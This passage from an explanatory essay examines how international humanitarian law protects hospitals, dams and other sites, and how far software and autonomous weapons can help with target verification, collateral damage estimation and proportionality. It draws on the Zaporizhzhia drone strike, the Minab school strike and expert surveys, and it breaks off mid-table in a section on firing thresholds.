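Some objects have protection beyond the general test. A hospital keeps its protection unless someone uses it, outside its humanitarian work, to commit acts harmful to the enemy, such as firing from the roof or storing mortar rounds in the basement. Even then, under Article 13 of the Protocol and the Geneva Conventions, the attacker must first give a warning, with a reasonable deadline where appropriate, and may attack only if the warning goes unheeded. The attacker must still count the patients in the proportionality assessment and take precautions for them.

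Article 13 also lists things that do not end a civilian hospital's protection. Staff may carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients. Guards may stand at the door, rifles taken from the wounded may be kept in a storeroom, and soldiers may be there as patients. A drone overhead could therefore detect armed men, a pile of weapons and a stream of people in uniform without detecting anything that ends the hospital's protection. The warning is a separate difficulty for an autonomous weapon, because somebody must reach the staff, set a deadline they can meet and find out whether the harmful acts have stopped.

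Article 54 protects objects that civilians need to survive, such as crops, livestock and drinking water installations. It forbids attacking them in order to deny their sustenance value to civilians or the enemy. It makes exceptions for supplies that only the enemy's forces consume and for objects used in direct support of military action, but it forbids attacking the second kind if the attack is expected to leave civilians so short of food or water that they starve or have to move. An observer looking at a pumping station would therefore have to know how many people drink from it and whether they have another source of water.

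Article 56 can forbid attacks on dams, dykes and nuclear power stations even when they are military objectives. It bans attacks on these installations, or on military objectives nearby, that might release floodwater or radiation and so cause severe losses among civilians. The exceptions are narrow. For example, a nuclear station loses this protection only if it supplies electricity in regular, significant and direct support of military operations and attacking it is the only feasible way to end that support. The United States objects to this special rule and applies the ordinary rules on attacks instead.

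Schools have no comparable regime and are civilian objects, like houses. If an attacker doubts whether the enemy is using a school for military purposes, Article 52(3) requires the attacker to presume that it is not.

### No-strike lists, map exclusions and emblems

A picture seldom settles whether a site is protected, so armies keep no-strike lists of places their forces should not attack. Each entry typically gives the site's name, type and coordinates. Software can instantly compare a proposed target with thousands of entries, even at night or in fog, and alert the approver or block the request. This check is probably the most dependable help a machine can give in protecting large, permanent sites such as dams and city hospitals.

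A no-strike list protects a building only if its entry is correct and someone checks it. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, when US databases still placed the embassy at an address it had left three years earlier. In 2015, a US gunship crew attacked a hospital in Kunduz that was on the no-strike list, after taking off without the list.

Many protected sites are never recorded on a map. A clinic may have opened in a cellar last month, or families may have moved into a workshop the night before. Aid organisations can send armies their coordinates, but some medical workers in Syria grew reluctant to do so after bombs hit hospitals whose positions they had shared. A blank space on the map means only that nobody has recorded a protected site there, so it is a serious mistake for software to treat the space as free of them.

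Map exclusions turn entries into areas that a weapon may not strike. A 50-metre exclusion around the clinic would allow an attack on the truck 80 metres away, even with a munition whose fragments could reach the wards, while a 100-metre exclusion would rule out that attack. Jamming can also cause a weapon to miscalculate its position and cross the real boundary while its map shows it outside the excluded area. A boundary around a known building does not protect the ambulance parked down the street.

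Recognition software can look for protective emblems. The red cross, red crescent and red crystal mark medical sites and vehicles, a blue and white shield marks cultural property, and three orange circles in a row mark dams, dykes and nuclear power stations. An annex to Additional Protocol I recommends painting the red parts of the medical emblems over black primer so that infrared instruments can pick them out. Snow, dust, rubble or a low viewing angle can still hide the emblems.

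A hospital without an emblem is still protected, because the emblem only shows a status the hospital already has. Some hospitals leave it off for fear of attracting attack. Software trained on pictures of marked hospitals may treat an unmarked roof as evidence that a building is something else. Misuse of the emblem can cause the opposite error. Fighters who paint a red cross on an ammunition truck break the law, but a machine that always spares the emblem will spare the truck. This error seems much safer, because an officer can investigate a suspicious ambulance, whereas a machine that had learned to discount emblems after a few abuses would endanger all genuine hospitals and ambulances that display them.

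In 2022 the ICRC published proposals for a digital emblem, meant mainly to protect the computers and networks of medical and humanitarian organisations in cyber operations. Designers want attackers to be able to check for the emblem without revealing that they are planning an attack, and they want a trusted authority to vouch for each emblem so that it is hard to forge. A similar signal from the clinic might one day reach a drone through smoke that hides a painted cross. But it would need power and a working connection, which clinics in war often lack, and it would reveal the clinic's position to an enemy willing to attack it.

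### The Zaporizhzhia fuel station

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a fuel station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. The Insider reported that it killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. How the drone chose its target is less certain.

Kramer (2026) gives the fullest account in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, drawing on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and a forensic team. According to them, operators programmed the drone, a small model called the Molniya, to fly to a particular fuel station. Near the station, its software was to choose the exact target, most likely propane tanks, which it had learned to recognise. On the way in, the drone failed to get round a building and hit a wall.

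Independent evidence supports part of this. Reporters for The New York Times saw the debris of two such drones that had not exploded and photographed the small computer in each. The American chip company Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed its Jetson Orin, a commercial module that costs a few hundred dollars. But Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's article.

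Ukrainian investigators also reported that the drones had cameras but no antennas, and that the fatal one flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. If so, nobody was steering it by radio, but it could still have been flying to fixed coordinates rather than choosing its own target. The evidence that it chose its target comes from the unencrypted module, where officials said they found terrain images for navigation and code showing which kinds of object the drone would attack. They may well have interpreted these correctly, but they belong to one side in the war. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, told Kramer this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

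Even by the Ukrainian account, people chose the fuel station and the software chose only which part of it to hit. Recognising a propane tank does not show whether military forces use the propane. Unless the operators had evidence that the station was supplying Ukrainian forces, the drone would have struck a civilian object even if it had flown perfectly and identified every tank. Meduza mentions no military use of the station. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had aimed at civilian objects such as fuel pumps and tanks in these trials, as well as at military recruitment centres, and that the reason was unclear.

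A navigation failure seems to have caused the deaths. Kramer notes that some experts consider weapons with onboard recognition safer than shells and unguided bombs because they can make a decision before striking. That would have helped the people by the wall only if the software, besides looking for tanks, had also looked for bystanders along its approach and been able to steer away from them.

### The Minab school

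On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), two US Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Other counts differ, and Iranian officials told Stewart and Zengerle (2026) of Reuters that more than 175 children and teachers had died.

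The United States had not publicly accepted responsibility by late September, although officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry described the strike as an American error. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. The Pentagon had not released the inquiry's report.

The school stood on land that was once part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound in Iran. Satellite images from 2013 show one compound, but by 2016 a fence separated the school from the base and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. A 2018 image shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. Anyone who looked at a recent image to check what the site was used for would have had a good chance of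 recognising a school.

In *USA/Iran*, Amnesty International found that guided weapons directly struck the school and 12 structures in the neighbouring compound, which suggests that the missiles did not go astray. The inquiry therefore has to explain why the school was on the target list, and several accounts have emerged.

Officials involved in the inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that the site was still classified as a Guard facility. An analyst had noticed changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* relays a New York Times report that targeting officials had relied on seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. That is hard to reconcile with the public images, because a picture from about 2019 should have shown the wall and the playground. The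 imagery may have been older or less detailed than the report suggests.

CNN's sources put more of the blame on commanders. According to Straight Arrow News, three people familiar with the decisions said that the databases flagged some Iranian records as outdated and needing review, and that senior commanders approved some strikes anyway. Two of them said commanders did this for "expediency" and that it directly contributed to the strike on the school. If they are right, better software for finding stale records would have made little difference, because the warnings had already reached someone who chose to go ahead.

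In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission offered another explanation. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission reported that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and had not adequately verified it. This could fit with the stale record, since a report of a commander would seem more believable at a "Guard facility" than at a primary school. Without the Pentagon's findings, outsiders cannot tell how much each piece of information mattered.

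The mission found no evidence of military use of the school and concluded that the United States had acted recklessly, in what amounted to a war crime. According to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*, it applied a standard of "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower than a criminal court's, and based its report on 73 interviews, images and expert advice. The Pentagon declined to comment on the report. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thought the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. Amann and Dannenbaum (2026), in *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*, were still examining American accountability in November.

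In May a US commander called the inquiry "complex" because, he said, the school was on an active cruise missile base. A school does not become a military objective by being beside a base, or even inside one, but an attack on the base might damage it, so the attacker has to consider how to avoid that. Amnesty International suggested striking at night, when the school would have been empty, or warning the civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that reliance on outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

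### What is known about AI's part in Minab

Staff at US Central Command, which ran the attack, put the site's record into Maven with those of other potential targets, and Maven recommended it as one of the targets for the first day. People involved in the inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes, and that some staff had relied on it too heavily. Some expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function to re-check the intelligence behind a target, according to a person familiar with the matter.

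None of this shows that a machine decided to attack a school. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) makes the same point and cites Central Command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, who said humans kept final authority over what to attack and when. The published accounts do not establish how Maven ranked the site, whether its users could see the warnings CNN's sources described, or whether a slower process would have caught the error.

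The wrong classification was years old, and the same error in a typed list could have led to the same strike. The software plausibly shortened the time in which somebody could have checked a recent image. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the Pentagon had cut Central Command's civilian harm team from ten people to one. No member of such a team reviewed the Minab site. Mapping the civilian surroundings of a target was part of that team's job, though the officials did not claim that a review would certainly have raised the alarm.

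The approver needs records to interpret the drone's images of the town. In Minab, someone could have used a recent image to correct the record. A machine that compared images with records and reported mismatches would be useful in both places, if someone had the time and authority to act on its reports.

### Knock-on harm

The victims in Zaporizhzhia and Minab were close to the explosions. A strike on infrastructure can also harm people too far away to appear on any camera pointed at the target. Suppose the approver grants a strike on the substation at an hour when nobody is near it, because the substation powers the enemy's radar. The drone's pictures afterwards show broken transformers and no casualties.

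The clinic switches to its generator, but it has diesel for only two days, and replacing the transformers will take weeks. On the third day the oxygen machines and the medicine refrigerator stop. The town's water pumps had no generator and stopped at once, so people have been drinking from the river. The clinic gets more patients as it becomes less able to treat them. Something similar happened on a much larger scale in the 1991 Gulf War, when US-led attacks on Iraq's electricity system also disabled water pumping and sewage treatment, and disease spread among civilians.

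The observer's image cannot show such a chain of connections and reserves. Cables run underground or out of the frame, and even when a line is visible, the observer cannot tell which way the current flows or whether the clinic has another supply. The hospital's manager knows how much diesel is in the generator, and the power company's engineers know when a repair might be possible. Software could trace thousands of such links faster than a person if it had a good map of them. In wartime that map quickly goes out of date as crews reroute power around damage, and the software then has the same weakness as an outdated no-strike list.

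Two strikes can also do harm together that neither would do alone. Another observer's request to strike the fuel station the next day may look acceptable, with a few army trucks at the pumps and no residents nearby. But the clinic has been buying diesel there for its generator since the power failed. Headquarters could notice this if it kept track of both strikes and knew about the generator. A loitering munition with a target profile for army trucks at fuel stations could not detect it.

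Lawyers disagree about which indirect harms an attacker must consider. The ICRC holds that the proportionality assessment must include indirect harm that an attacker can reasonably foresee, while the US Department of Defense's law of war manual excludes harm it regards as remote. A hospital losing power after a strike on its substation is among the easier effects to foresee, at least for someone who knows the two are connected. An engineer who knew the network might point out that the radar has its own power line, which could be cut without affecting the clinic's supply.

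## Estimating civilian harm and weighing it against military advantage

Suppose an officer has established that the truck by the workshop is taking ammunition to the mortar at the edge of town. The truck is a lawful target, but the officer must still apply the proportionality rule. EJIL: Talk!'s *Chatham House Report on Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* notes that the rule covers only incidental harm, meaning harm that occurs in the course of an attack on a military objective.

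Zając (2023), a philosopher at the Polish Academy of Sciences, divides the judgement into three tasks: estimating the civilian harm, assessing the military advantage, and deciding whether the harm is excessive. He argues that different people can do the tasks, and that software could estimate harm at least as well as human analysts. He thinks people must still assess the advantage and decide what is excessive, though they can sometimes do so hours or days before a strike.

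### How armies estimate harm

Armies call estimating civilian harm "collateral damage estimation". The French armed forces' doctrine centre considers an estimate essential before any use of weapons, because it helps the decision-maker weigh the risk to civilians against the expected advantage (CICDE, 2014).

The American method is the best documented. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) describes it, and a later edition (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2015) allowed release to foreign governments for combined operations. The edition after that is classified, according to the trade publication Defense Daily, so some details below may have changed. A course syllabus (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2026) still lists a casualty worksheet, tables of weapons' effects and dedicated software, which suggests that the general approach has survived.

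An analyst starts with the target's position and size, the available weapons, the distance to the nearest civilian objects, and what nearby buildings are made of and used for. Reference tables give each weapon a "collateral effects radius", the distance beyond which the method treats the remaining danger to civilians as acceptable. Engineers can calculate how far fragments fly, but somebody had to decide how much danger is acceptable, so the tables contain a value judgement before any commander uses them.

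The analyst then works through up to five levels:

1. Confirm what the target is and look for civilian objects nearby.
2. Compare their distance with the effects of a broad class of weapon.
3. Repeat the comparison for a particular weapon.
4. Consider changes that would reduce the harm, such as a different fuse, and the shelter that surrounding walls would give.
5. Estimate how many civilians the strike would kill or injure.

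The analyst can stop at the first level that shows a low risk, provided the attackers keep to the weapons and methods assumed there. The analyst estimates the number of casualties only at the fifth level, so a strike that passes at the second can go ahead without such an estimate.

The analyst estimates casualties by multiplying the floor area the weapon would affect by the usual density of people in that kind of building at that hour, and then by the share of them likely to become casualties. With invented figures for the workshop, an affected area of 200 square metres and a density of two people per 100 square metres would put four people in the affected area. If half of them would become casualties, the estimate is two.

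The estimate also helps determine who may approve the strike. Under the older rules, a local commander could usually approve a strike with a low estimate, while requests with a high estimate went up the chain of command. If the casualty estimate exceeded a number fixed for the campaign, called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the request went to the defense secretary or the president. A Joint Staff briefing cites a separate instruction for this "sensitive target" review. An estimate that is slightly too low can therefore leave an officer to decide on a strike that should have gone to someone more senior.

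### People the estimate misses

The 2009 method does not count people passing through, such as drivers and pedestrians, when intelligence cannot reasonably predict their presence. The estimate would leave out the ambulance that pulls up at the clinic and a customer walking to the workshop.

The method also leaves out weapon malfunctions and secondary explosions. This is a serious gap here because the target is a truck full of mortar rounds, which could explode and harm the clinic 80 metres away even if a small munition alone would not reach it. Commanders have to consider that risk separately, and an approver who sees only the final figure may not know that the figure excludes it.

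People indoors are also hard to count. A table of typical occupancy would show a vehicle workshop as nearly empty at night, even if families had moved in because their own homes were near the front. Analysts try to correct for this by watching the routines of the people around a target, and Defense Daily reports that US analysts also use algorithms to inform targeting. But a drone can record only people who go in or out, so it would miss families who were too frightened of the shelling to leave.

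A radius drawn around the truck or the substation also leaves out the clinic patients who depend on the substation's power. Zając insists that such indirect harm must count, at least ethically, and proposes storing the locations of essential infrastructure in a weapon's memory and restricting attacks on them. He argues that these locations rarely change in a war. That is true of the substation, but the clinic's dependence on it changes whenever the clinic's generator runs short of diesel.

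Armies could check their estimates of civilian harm against the results of strikes. Defense Daily reports an argument for recalibrating the US method this way, because its estimates might be too high for some kinds of strike and too low for others. Recalibration would give commanders more freedom to attack where the estimates are too high and protect civilians where they are too low. The Pentagon says it routinely updates the method using analysis of weapons and strikes. These updates can only be as accurate as the count of the dead, and a count made from the air will miss people killed inside buildings, whom the original estimate also missed.

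### What an average hides

Say that the report of families sheltering in the workshop is two days old. An intelligence officer thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the building is empty and a 30 per cent chance that it holds 12 people. If a strike on the truck would kill everyone inside, the mean number of deaths is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 12 = 3.6.

In this case, either nobody dies or 12 people do, so an approver who reads "3.6 expected deaths" may wrongly imagine three or four victims. If the approver is authorised to accept up to five deaths, the strike's average falls within the limit, even though the strike would kill more than twice that many people if it killed anyone.

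The mean can also mislead an approver who is comparing strikes. A strike on a house where four people are certain to be at home has a mean of four deaths and looks worse than the strike on the workshop, even though only the workshop strike could kill 12. Averages are more useful for planning many strikes. Ten independent strikes with the workshop's odds would kill 36 people on average, and the chance that at least one of them killed 12 would be about 97 per cent.

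The treaty prohibits attacks that "may be expected" to cause excessive harm, but it does not define "expected" as a statistical average. An estimate that listed both outcomes and their probabilities would let the approver decide how much weight to give the worse one. It would also show that the assessment depends on the 30 per cent figure, which another look at the workshop might change.

### What the mortar is worth

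The military advantage has to be "concrete and direct". Zając follows the ICRC's commentary on the treaty and takes this to mean gaining ground or weakening the enemy's forces. How much an advantage is worth depends on the commander's plan. In Zając's example, destroying a single tank may matter little unless it is blocking the road the commander has chosen for a major offensive.

The mortar's value could change just as much. In the morning it is firing on the only road the attacking army can use to evacuate its wounded, so silencing it might save dozens of soldiers. By the afternoon the last ambulance has left and the mortar threatens nobody in particular, though it could fire again tomorrow. By evening its crew has abandoned it. Destroying it then would gain almost nothing and might deprive the attackers of a weapon they could capture. The truck's value falls with the mortar's, except that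 its ammunition might still supply another mortar.

A drone watching the truck may have none of this information. A drone above the mortar could detect the flash when it fires, but it could not identify the road as an evacuation route unless someone had supplied that information. A mortar with no crew beside it may be abandoned, or the crew may be hiding from the drone. Headquarters might know about the road but not that the crew has gone.

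Zając assigns the assessment of important targets to senior commanders because they can see the larger operation. He cites the view that small-unit commanders often do not know a target's place in the overall plan and should not halt an attack on such a target on their own unless civilian harm would be extreme. This advice is sound for judging the target's value but less sound for judging the harm, because the soldier nearest the target may be the first to see children at a window.

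Senior commanders can also misjudge military value. Zając notes that commanders may be attached to useless positions or overvalue outdated equipment, and he applies the standard of a reasonable commander to these judgements too.

An officer must also decide how much of the operation to count. *Reflections on "Incidental Harm"* (2018) reports agreement that the assessment covers neither a single strike nor a whole campaign. An officer could reasonably consider the truck, the mortar and the protection of the evacuation route together. But the more of the operation the officer counts towards the advantage, the more of its civilian victims the officer must count as well. Counting the success of the whole evacuation as the advantage but only the deaths at the workshop as the harm would distort the comparison.

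### The reasonable commander

In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia and considered how to judge whether civilian harm is "excessive". It thought a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably weigh military advantage and civilian harm differently, and suggested using the judgement of a "reasonable military commander". In 2003, the tribunal convicted Stanislav Galić, a general who had commanded forces besieging Sarajevo. Its judges asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

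Under this standard, a court judges the decision by what the commander knew or should have found out at the time. An attack that kills 12 people in a workshop may still have been lawful if every available source showed the building to be empty. A commander who ignored the report about the families may have acted unlawfully even if they happened to be out and nobody died. Two reasonable commanders could also disagree about the truck and both act lawfully.

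The disagreement persists because the two sides of the comparison have no common unit. The harm consists of deaths, injuries and damaged buildings, while the advantage might be a quiet road or a delayed enemy attack. Zając discusses a proposal by the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who would trade the lives of an army's own soldiers against those of enemy civilians at roughly one to one. This ratio can be roughly applied when silencing the mortar would save a known number of wounded soldiers, but not when it would allow an offensive to start on a particular day. Hurka himself says the comparison cannot be precise.

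Another proposal is to grade both harm and advantage as marginal, moderate or substantial and compare the grades in a three-by-three grid. Zając says this improves somewhat on the law's own guidance, but points out that officers would then argue about what "moderate" means.

Scholars disagree about close cases, which matter most to the people in the workshop. Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli authority on the law of war, takes "excessive" to cover only disproportion that is not in doubt, so a doubtful attack may go ahead. Adil Haque, an American legal philosopher, argues that harming civilians is wrong unless there is decisive reason to think it justified, so soldiers may launch only clearly proportionate attacks. Zając adds that vagueness tends to benefit the attacker, because commanders often overrate the advantage of their own plans and value their troops' lives above those of enemy civilians.

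### What experts answered when asked for a number

The lack of a formula might not matter much if reasonable commanders shared a rough sense of what is excessive. *Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) tested whether they do. The participants were 289 academic experts on the ethics and law of war from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 American lay people, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Proportionality in Public Policy*.

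Each participant read about attacks on two targets, an enemy's main headquarters and a relatively small airbase. Those who accepted a target as legitimate could answer that the attack was permissible only if it posed no risk to civilian life, that it was permissible with almost any number of civilian deaths, or that it was permissible up to a number of deaths they named. They could also say they had no reasoned answer. The researchers varied details that should not affect the answer, such as the order of the targets, whether participants had just seen a number, and whether the attack had already happened.

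The table shows the answers of respondents who named a number, taken from the fuller results in the Israel Democracy Institute's *על הקושי לקבוע מהי פגיעה מידתית באזרחים בעת לחימה*. The middle half excludes the lowest and highest quarters of these answers.

| Group | Headquarters, median deaths allowed | Headquarters, middle half | Airbase, median deaths allowed | Airbase, middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
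| Academic experts | 125 | 50 to 500 | 50 | 15 to 100 |
| Officers | 50 | 30 to 200 | 50 | 20 to 100 |
| Lay people | 47.5 | 10 to 100 | 40 | 12 to 100 |

About a quarter of these academics would have allowed no more than 50 deaths at the headquarters, and another quarter would have allowed 500 or more. The 40th and 60th percentiles of their answers were 100 deaths apart. The means are almost useless because a few very large answers inflate them. For the airbase, the officers' mean was 30,888, but their median was 50.

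The experts did show some skill. They were less likely than lay people to choose the extreme options, and they allowed more deaths for the more valuable target. The officers' median answer was the same for both targets, but the researchers found the difference when they compared each officer's two answers.

Officers with combat experience differed little from those without it, but nationality mattered. American academics and officers allowed more deaths than their non-American counterparts and agreed less among themselves. For the headquarters, the interquartile range of answers was 1.15 times the median among non-American academics and 5.43 times the median among American officers.

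Proportionality judgements also seem to vary with the political views of the person judging. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, an earlier experiment by Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon, asked 331 lawyers and legal academics about a planned targeted killing. The Israel Democracy Institute puts the probability of judging the operation proportionate at 90.9 per cent among hawks, 78.1 per cent among centrists and 52.1 per cent among doves. Respondents were also more likely to approve when the goal was more important or the infringement of rights less severe.

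The casualty experiment does not show how far a real staff would disagree about the truck, because participants answered a questionnaire without a battle plan, a legal adviser or colleagues to argue with. In a reply that the Israel Democracy Institute published with the results, Mordechai Kremnitzer attributes the spread in answers to the vagueness of the rule, conflicting moral intuitions and differing views of the military advantage. If some participants thought that losing the headquarters would end the war and others thought the enemy would replace it in a week, they disagreed about the advantage before judging whether the deaths were excessive. More information about the plan might reduce that disagreement, but it would probably do less to reduce the rest. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, describes the remaining problem as a missing coefficient for converting military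 value into permitted deaths. "Nobody can actually say what this number should be," he told CFHU, a Canadian charity that supports the Hebrew University.

Scholars have drawn different conclusions from these findings. *In Bello Proportionality*, a later philosophical article, concludes that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. It proposes approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which focuses on the decision-maker's character. Amichai Cohen, an Israeli legal scholar, would rather judge the process, including whether the attacker gathered intelligence, planned to reduce the harm, gave warnings and investigated afterwards. He says the few international convictions for disproportionate attacks all involved a failure to take precautions, and that none rested on excessive harm alone. Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan themselves think it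 would be hasty to drop the proportionality rule, because experts agree about extreme cases.

### Fixing a casualty number in advance

Armies have nevertheless used numerical cut-offs. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American air commanders needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval for any strike they expected to kill more than 30 civilians. They proposed more than 50 such strikes, and he approved all of them.

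The United States dropped these values in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that the values had at least forced officials to discuss what civilian harm was acceptable in a particular theatre. The Pentagon says its estimation process is rigorous. Dropping the values may have stopped officers from treating them as allowances, but it also removed a fixed threshold at which officers had to ask somebody more senior.

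A numerical limit on civilian harm has a different function in an autonomous weapon, because the software attacks or holds fire without human approval. Zając proposes setting these limits for classes of military equipment. Every few days, commanders would decide how much civilian harm would be acceptable to destroy, say, a tank in a particular sector. The weapon would estimate the harm from each strike and compare it with that "price tag". For a specific, more important target, commanders would make an individual judgement shortly before launch.

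Daniele Amoroso, a legal scholar, objects that this reduces proportionality to arithmetic. Others say that nobody can know a radar's value in advance or state how many civilians a factory is worth. Zając replies that artillery and torpedoes also take time to reach their targets, so every attack relies on a judgement made beforehand. He thinks reasonable people would agree that killing 100 civilians to destroy a tank is nearly always excessive and that killing one is usually not. That answers the claim that advance judgements are impossible, but commanders must still choose a number between one and 100, where experts are least likely to agree.

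As a safeguard, Zając would have the weapon value a tank cautiously, counting only the general advantage of reducing the enemy's equipment and nothing for the tank's particular position. This usually undervalues the target and so protects civilians. But the weapon would overvalue an abandoned tank, because even the general advantage of destroying it is close to zero. Zając accepts that such a strike could not justify civilian harm and that a commander must allow for the weapon's inability to recognise abandoned equipment, though he notes that soldiers make the same mistake.

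Suppose the software in a weapon over the town allows up to two civilian deaths in a strike on a truck supplying the mortar. Whoever sets that limit fixes the truck's military value until someone changes the setting, even if the mortar's crew flees. They also decide whether the limit applies to the average or the worst case. If it applies to the average, the workshop's mean of 3.6 deaths would block the strike, but a 10 per cent chance of 12 deaths, and otherwise none, would pass because the mean is 1.2. Unless they add further rules, the software will not count injuries, damage to homes or the loss of the clinic's electricity.

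A commander who sets a limit for each munition can easily overlook the total. Ten munitions with the same setting could kill 20 people while each stayed within its limit, and the commander may never have considered whether 20 deaths would be excessive for what the ten strikes achieve. A threshold also doesn't account for alternatives. If the truck will leave the workshop in ten minutes and the attack can wait, the duty to take precautions may require waiting, even when the estimate is below two deaths. The threshold can serve as an upper limit, but software that attacks whenever the estimate is below it will accept avoidable deaths.

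### Where machine help reaches

The case for machine help is strongest for estimating harm. A program can compare several weapons and times of day much faster than an analyst can, and it can apply the same tables to every request. Zając adds that a human pilot who wants a strike to go ahead may lower the estimate to keep it under the limit. Software has no motive to do this, but its data can still be biased. If it makes a mistake about families in workshops, it will also repeat that mistake every time.

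Software can help less with assessing military advantage. It could show that the mortar has not fired for six hours, that the last ambulance has left, or that another unit has already destroyed the ammunition store. An officer who sees these updates might avoid relying in the evening on an assessment made that morning. But how much the road matters depends on what the commander plans to do next, and the program has that information only if someone has entered it.

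Winter, in *Autonomous Weapons in Humanitarian Law*, would also use algorithms to judge whether civilian harm is excessive. He regards proportionality as essentially utilitarian, requiring more gain than harm, and suggests that states base the algorithms on the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's methods for adding up pleasures and pains. He hopes that states would use the opportunity to set tougher standards than the present law. But the treaty uses the word "excessive", which need not mean "greater", and Bentham's methods need the common unit that the experts could not supply. Winter admits that the task is "fraught with difficulty" and does not say what the final algorithms should look like.

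A program could judge more consistently whether civilian harm is excessive. If it always allowed 50 deaths for a headquarters, the spread in the experiment would disappear, but nobody would have shown that 50 was right. Training it on past decisions would have the same weakness, because it would learn what commanders had approved, including any habit of undervaluing civilians.

Critics of such recommendations also worry that an approving officer who sees "proportionate" on a screen may look for reasons to agree instead of asking what the truck is worth and who might be in the workshop. The casualty experiment gives this worry some support, since seeing a number beforehand influenced the academics' and lay people's answers. It had no significant effect on the officers, who are more likely to use such a system. But a number in a questionnaire is a weaker influence than the output of an official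 system under time pressure, so the experiment is weak evidence either way.

This objection applies mainly to judging whether harm is excessive, and to judging military advantage when software gives a target a score. It applies less to estimates of blast and fragments, which people can test. Even so, an expected death toll of 3.6, shown alone, could sway the approver's decision. A more useful display would show a 70 per cent chance of no deaths and a 30 per cent chance of 12, warn that the truck's cargo might explode, and give no verdict on whether the strike was proportionate.

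## Deciding under doubt whether to fire, wait or look again

An officer who learns that there is a 30 per cent chance of families sheltering in the workshop can fire, hold fire, or gather more information before deciding. The officer has the same three options earlier, while nobody yet knows whether the men beside the truck are loading mortar rounds or exhaust pipes.

### Why most alarms can be false

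Suppose drones observe 1,000 people in and around the town in a day, and 20 of them are fighters. Recognition software flags 95 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the civilians. These figures are invented, and the software's accuracy is optimistic because a camera often cannot show who is a fighter. The software flags 19 of the 20 fighters and 49 of the 980 civilians, so only 19 of the 68 people it flags, or 28 per cent, are fighters.

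Civilians outnumber fighters by 49 to one here, so even a small error rate among civilians produces more false alarms than there are fighters to find. On a stretch of front where half the people were fighters, 95 per cent of the same software's alarms would be right. An approver who has heard only that the software is "95 per cent accurate" may wrongly take any alarm here to be almost certainly right.

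Charles Trumbull, a law professor and former State Department lawyer, describes a hypothetical drone in *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), published on Articles of War, a law of war blog at West Point, the US military academy. The drone searches for armoured vehicles and dives into them. It recognises 99 per cent of them but mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. If a batch of these drones met 100 armoured vehicles and ten buses, they would attack about 99 armoured vehicles and one bus. If they met one armoured vehicle and 30 buses, they would attack about one armoured vehicle and three buses.

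Trumbull would launch the drone at night, when school buses are usually parked and empty, and keep it at least 500 feet from schools. The software would be no better at telling a bus from an armoured vehicle, but it would encounter fewer buses, and a mistake would probably kill fewer people. In a town being shelled, the commander would also have to find out whether anyone was using school buses to evacuate residents at night.

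### A simple threshold for firing

How sure an officer should be depends on what each mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the target is lawful, C the cost of firing on a target that turns out to be protected, and M the cost of holding fire on a target that turns out to be lawful. Firing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C, and holding has an expected cost of *p* × M. Firing is the less costly choice when

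(1 − *p*) × C < *p* × M, which rearranges to *p* > C / (C + M).

If wrongly firing is 20 times as bad as wrongly holding fire, the probability that the target is a fighter must be above 20/21, or about 95 per cent, to justify firing. An alarm that is right 28 per cent of the time falls far short. If each missed fighter counts as one unit of harm, each civilian killed counts as 20. Firing on all 68 alarms would then do 981 units of harm, because 49 civilians would die and one fighter would escape. Never firing would do 20 units, because all 20 fighters would escape.

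The table shows how accurate the software would have to be for its alarms alone to reach the threshold, assuming it still detected 19 of the 20 fighters.

| Cost of wrongly firing, compared with wrongly holding | Probability needed to fire | Highest tolerable false-alarm rate among civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 1.9% |
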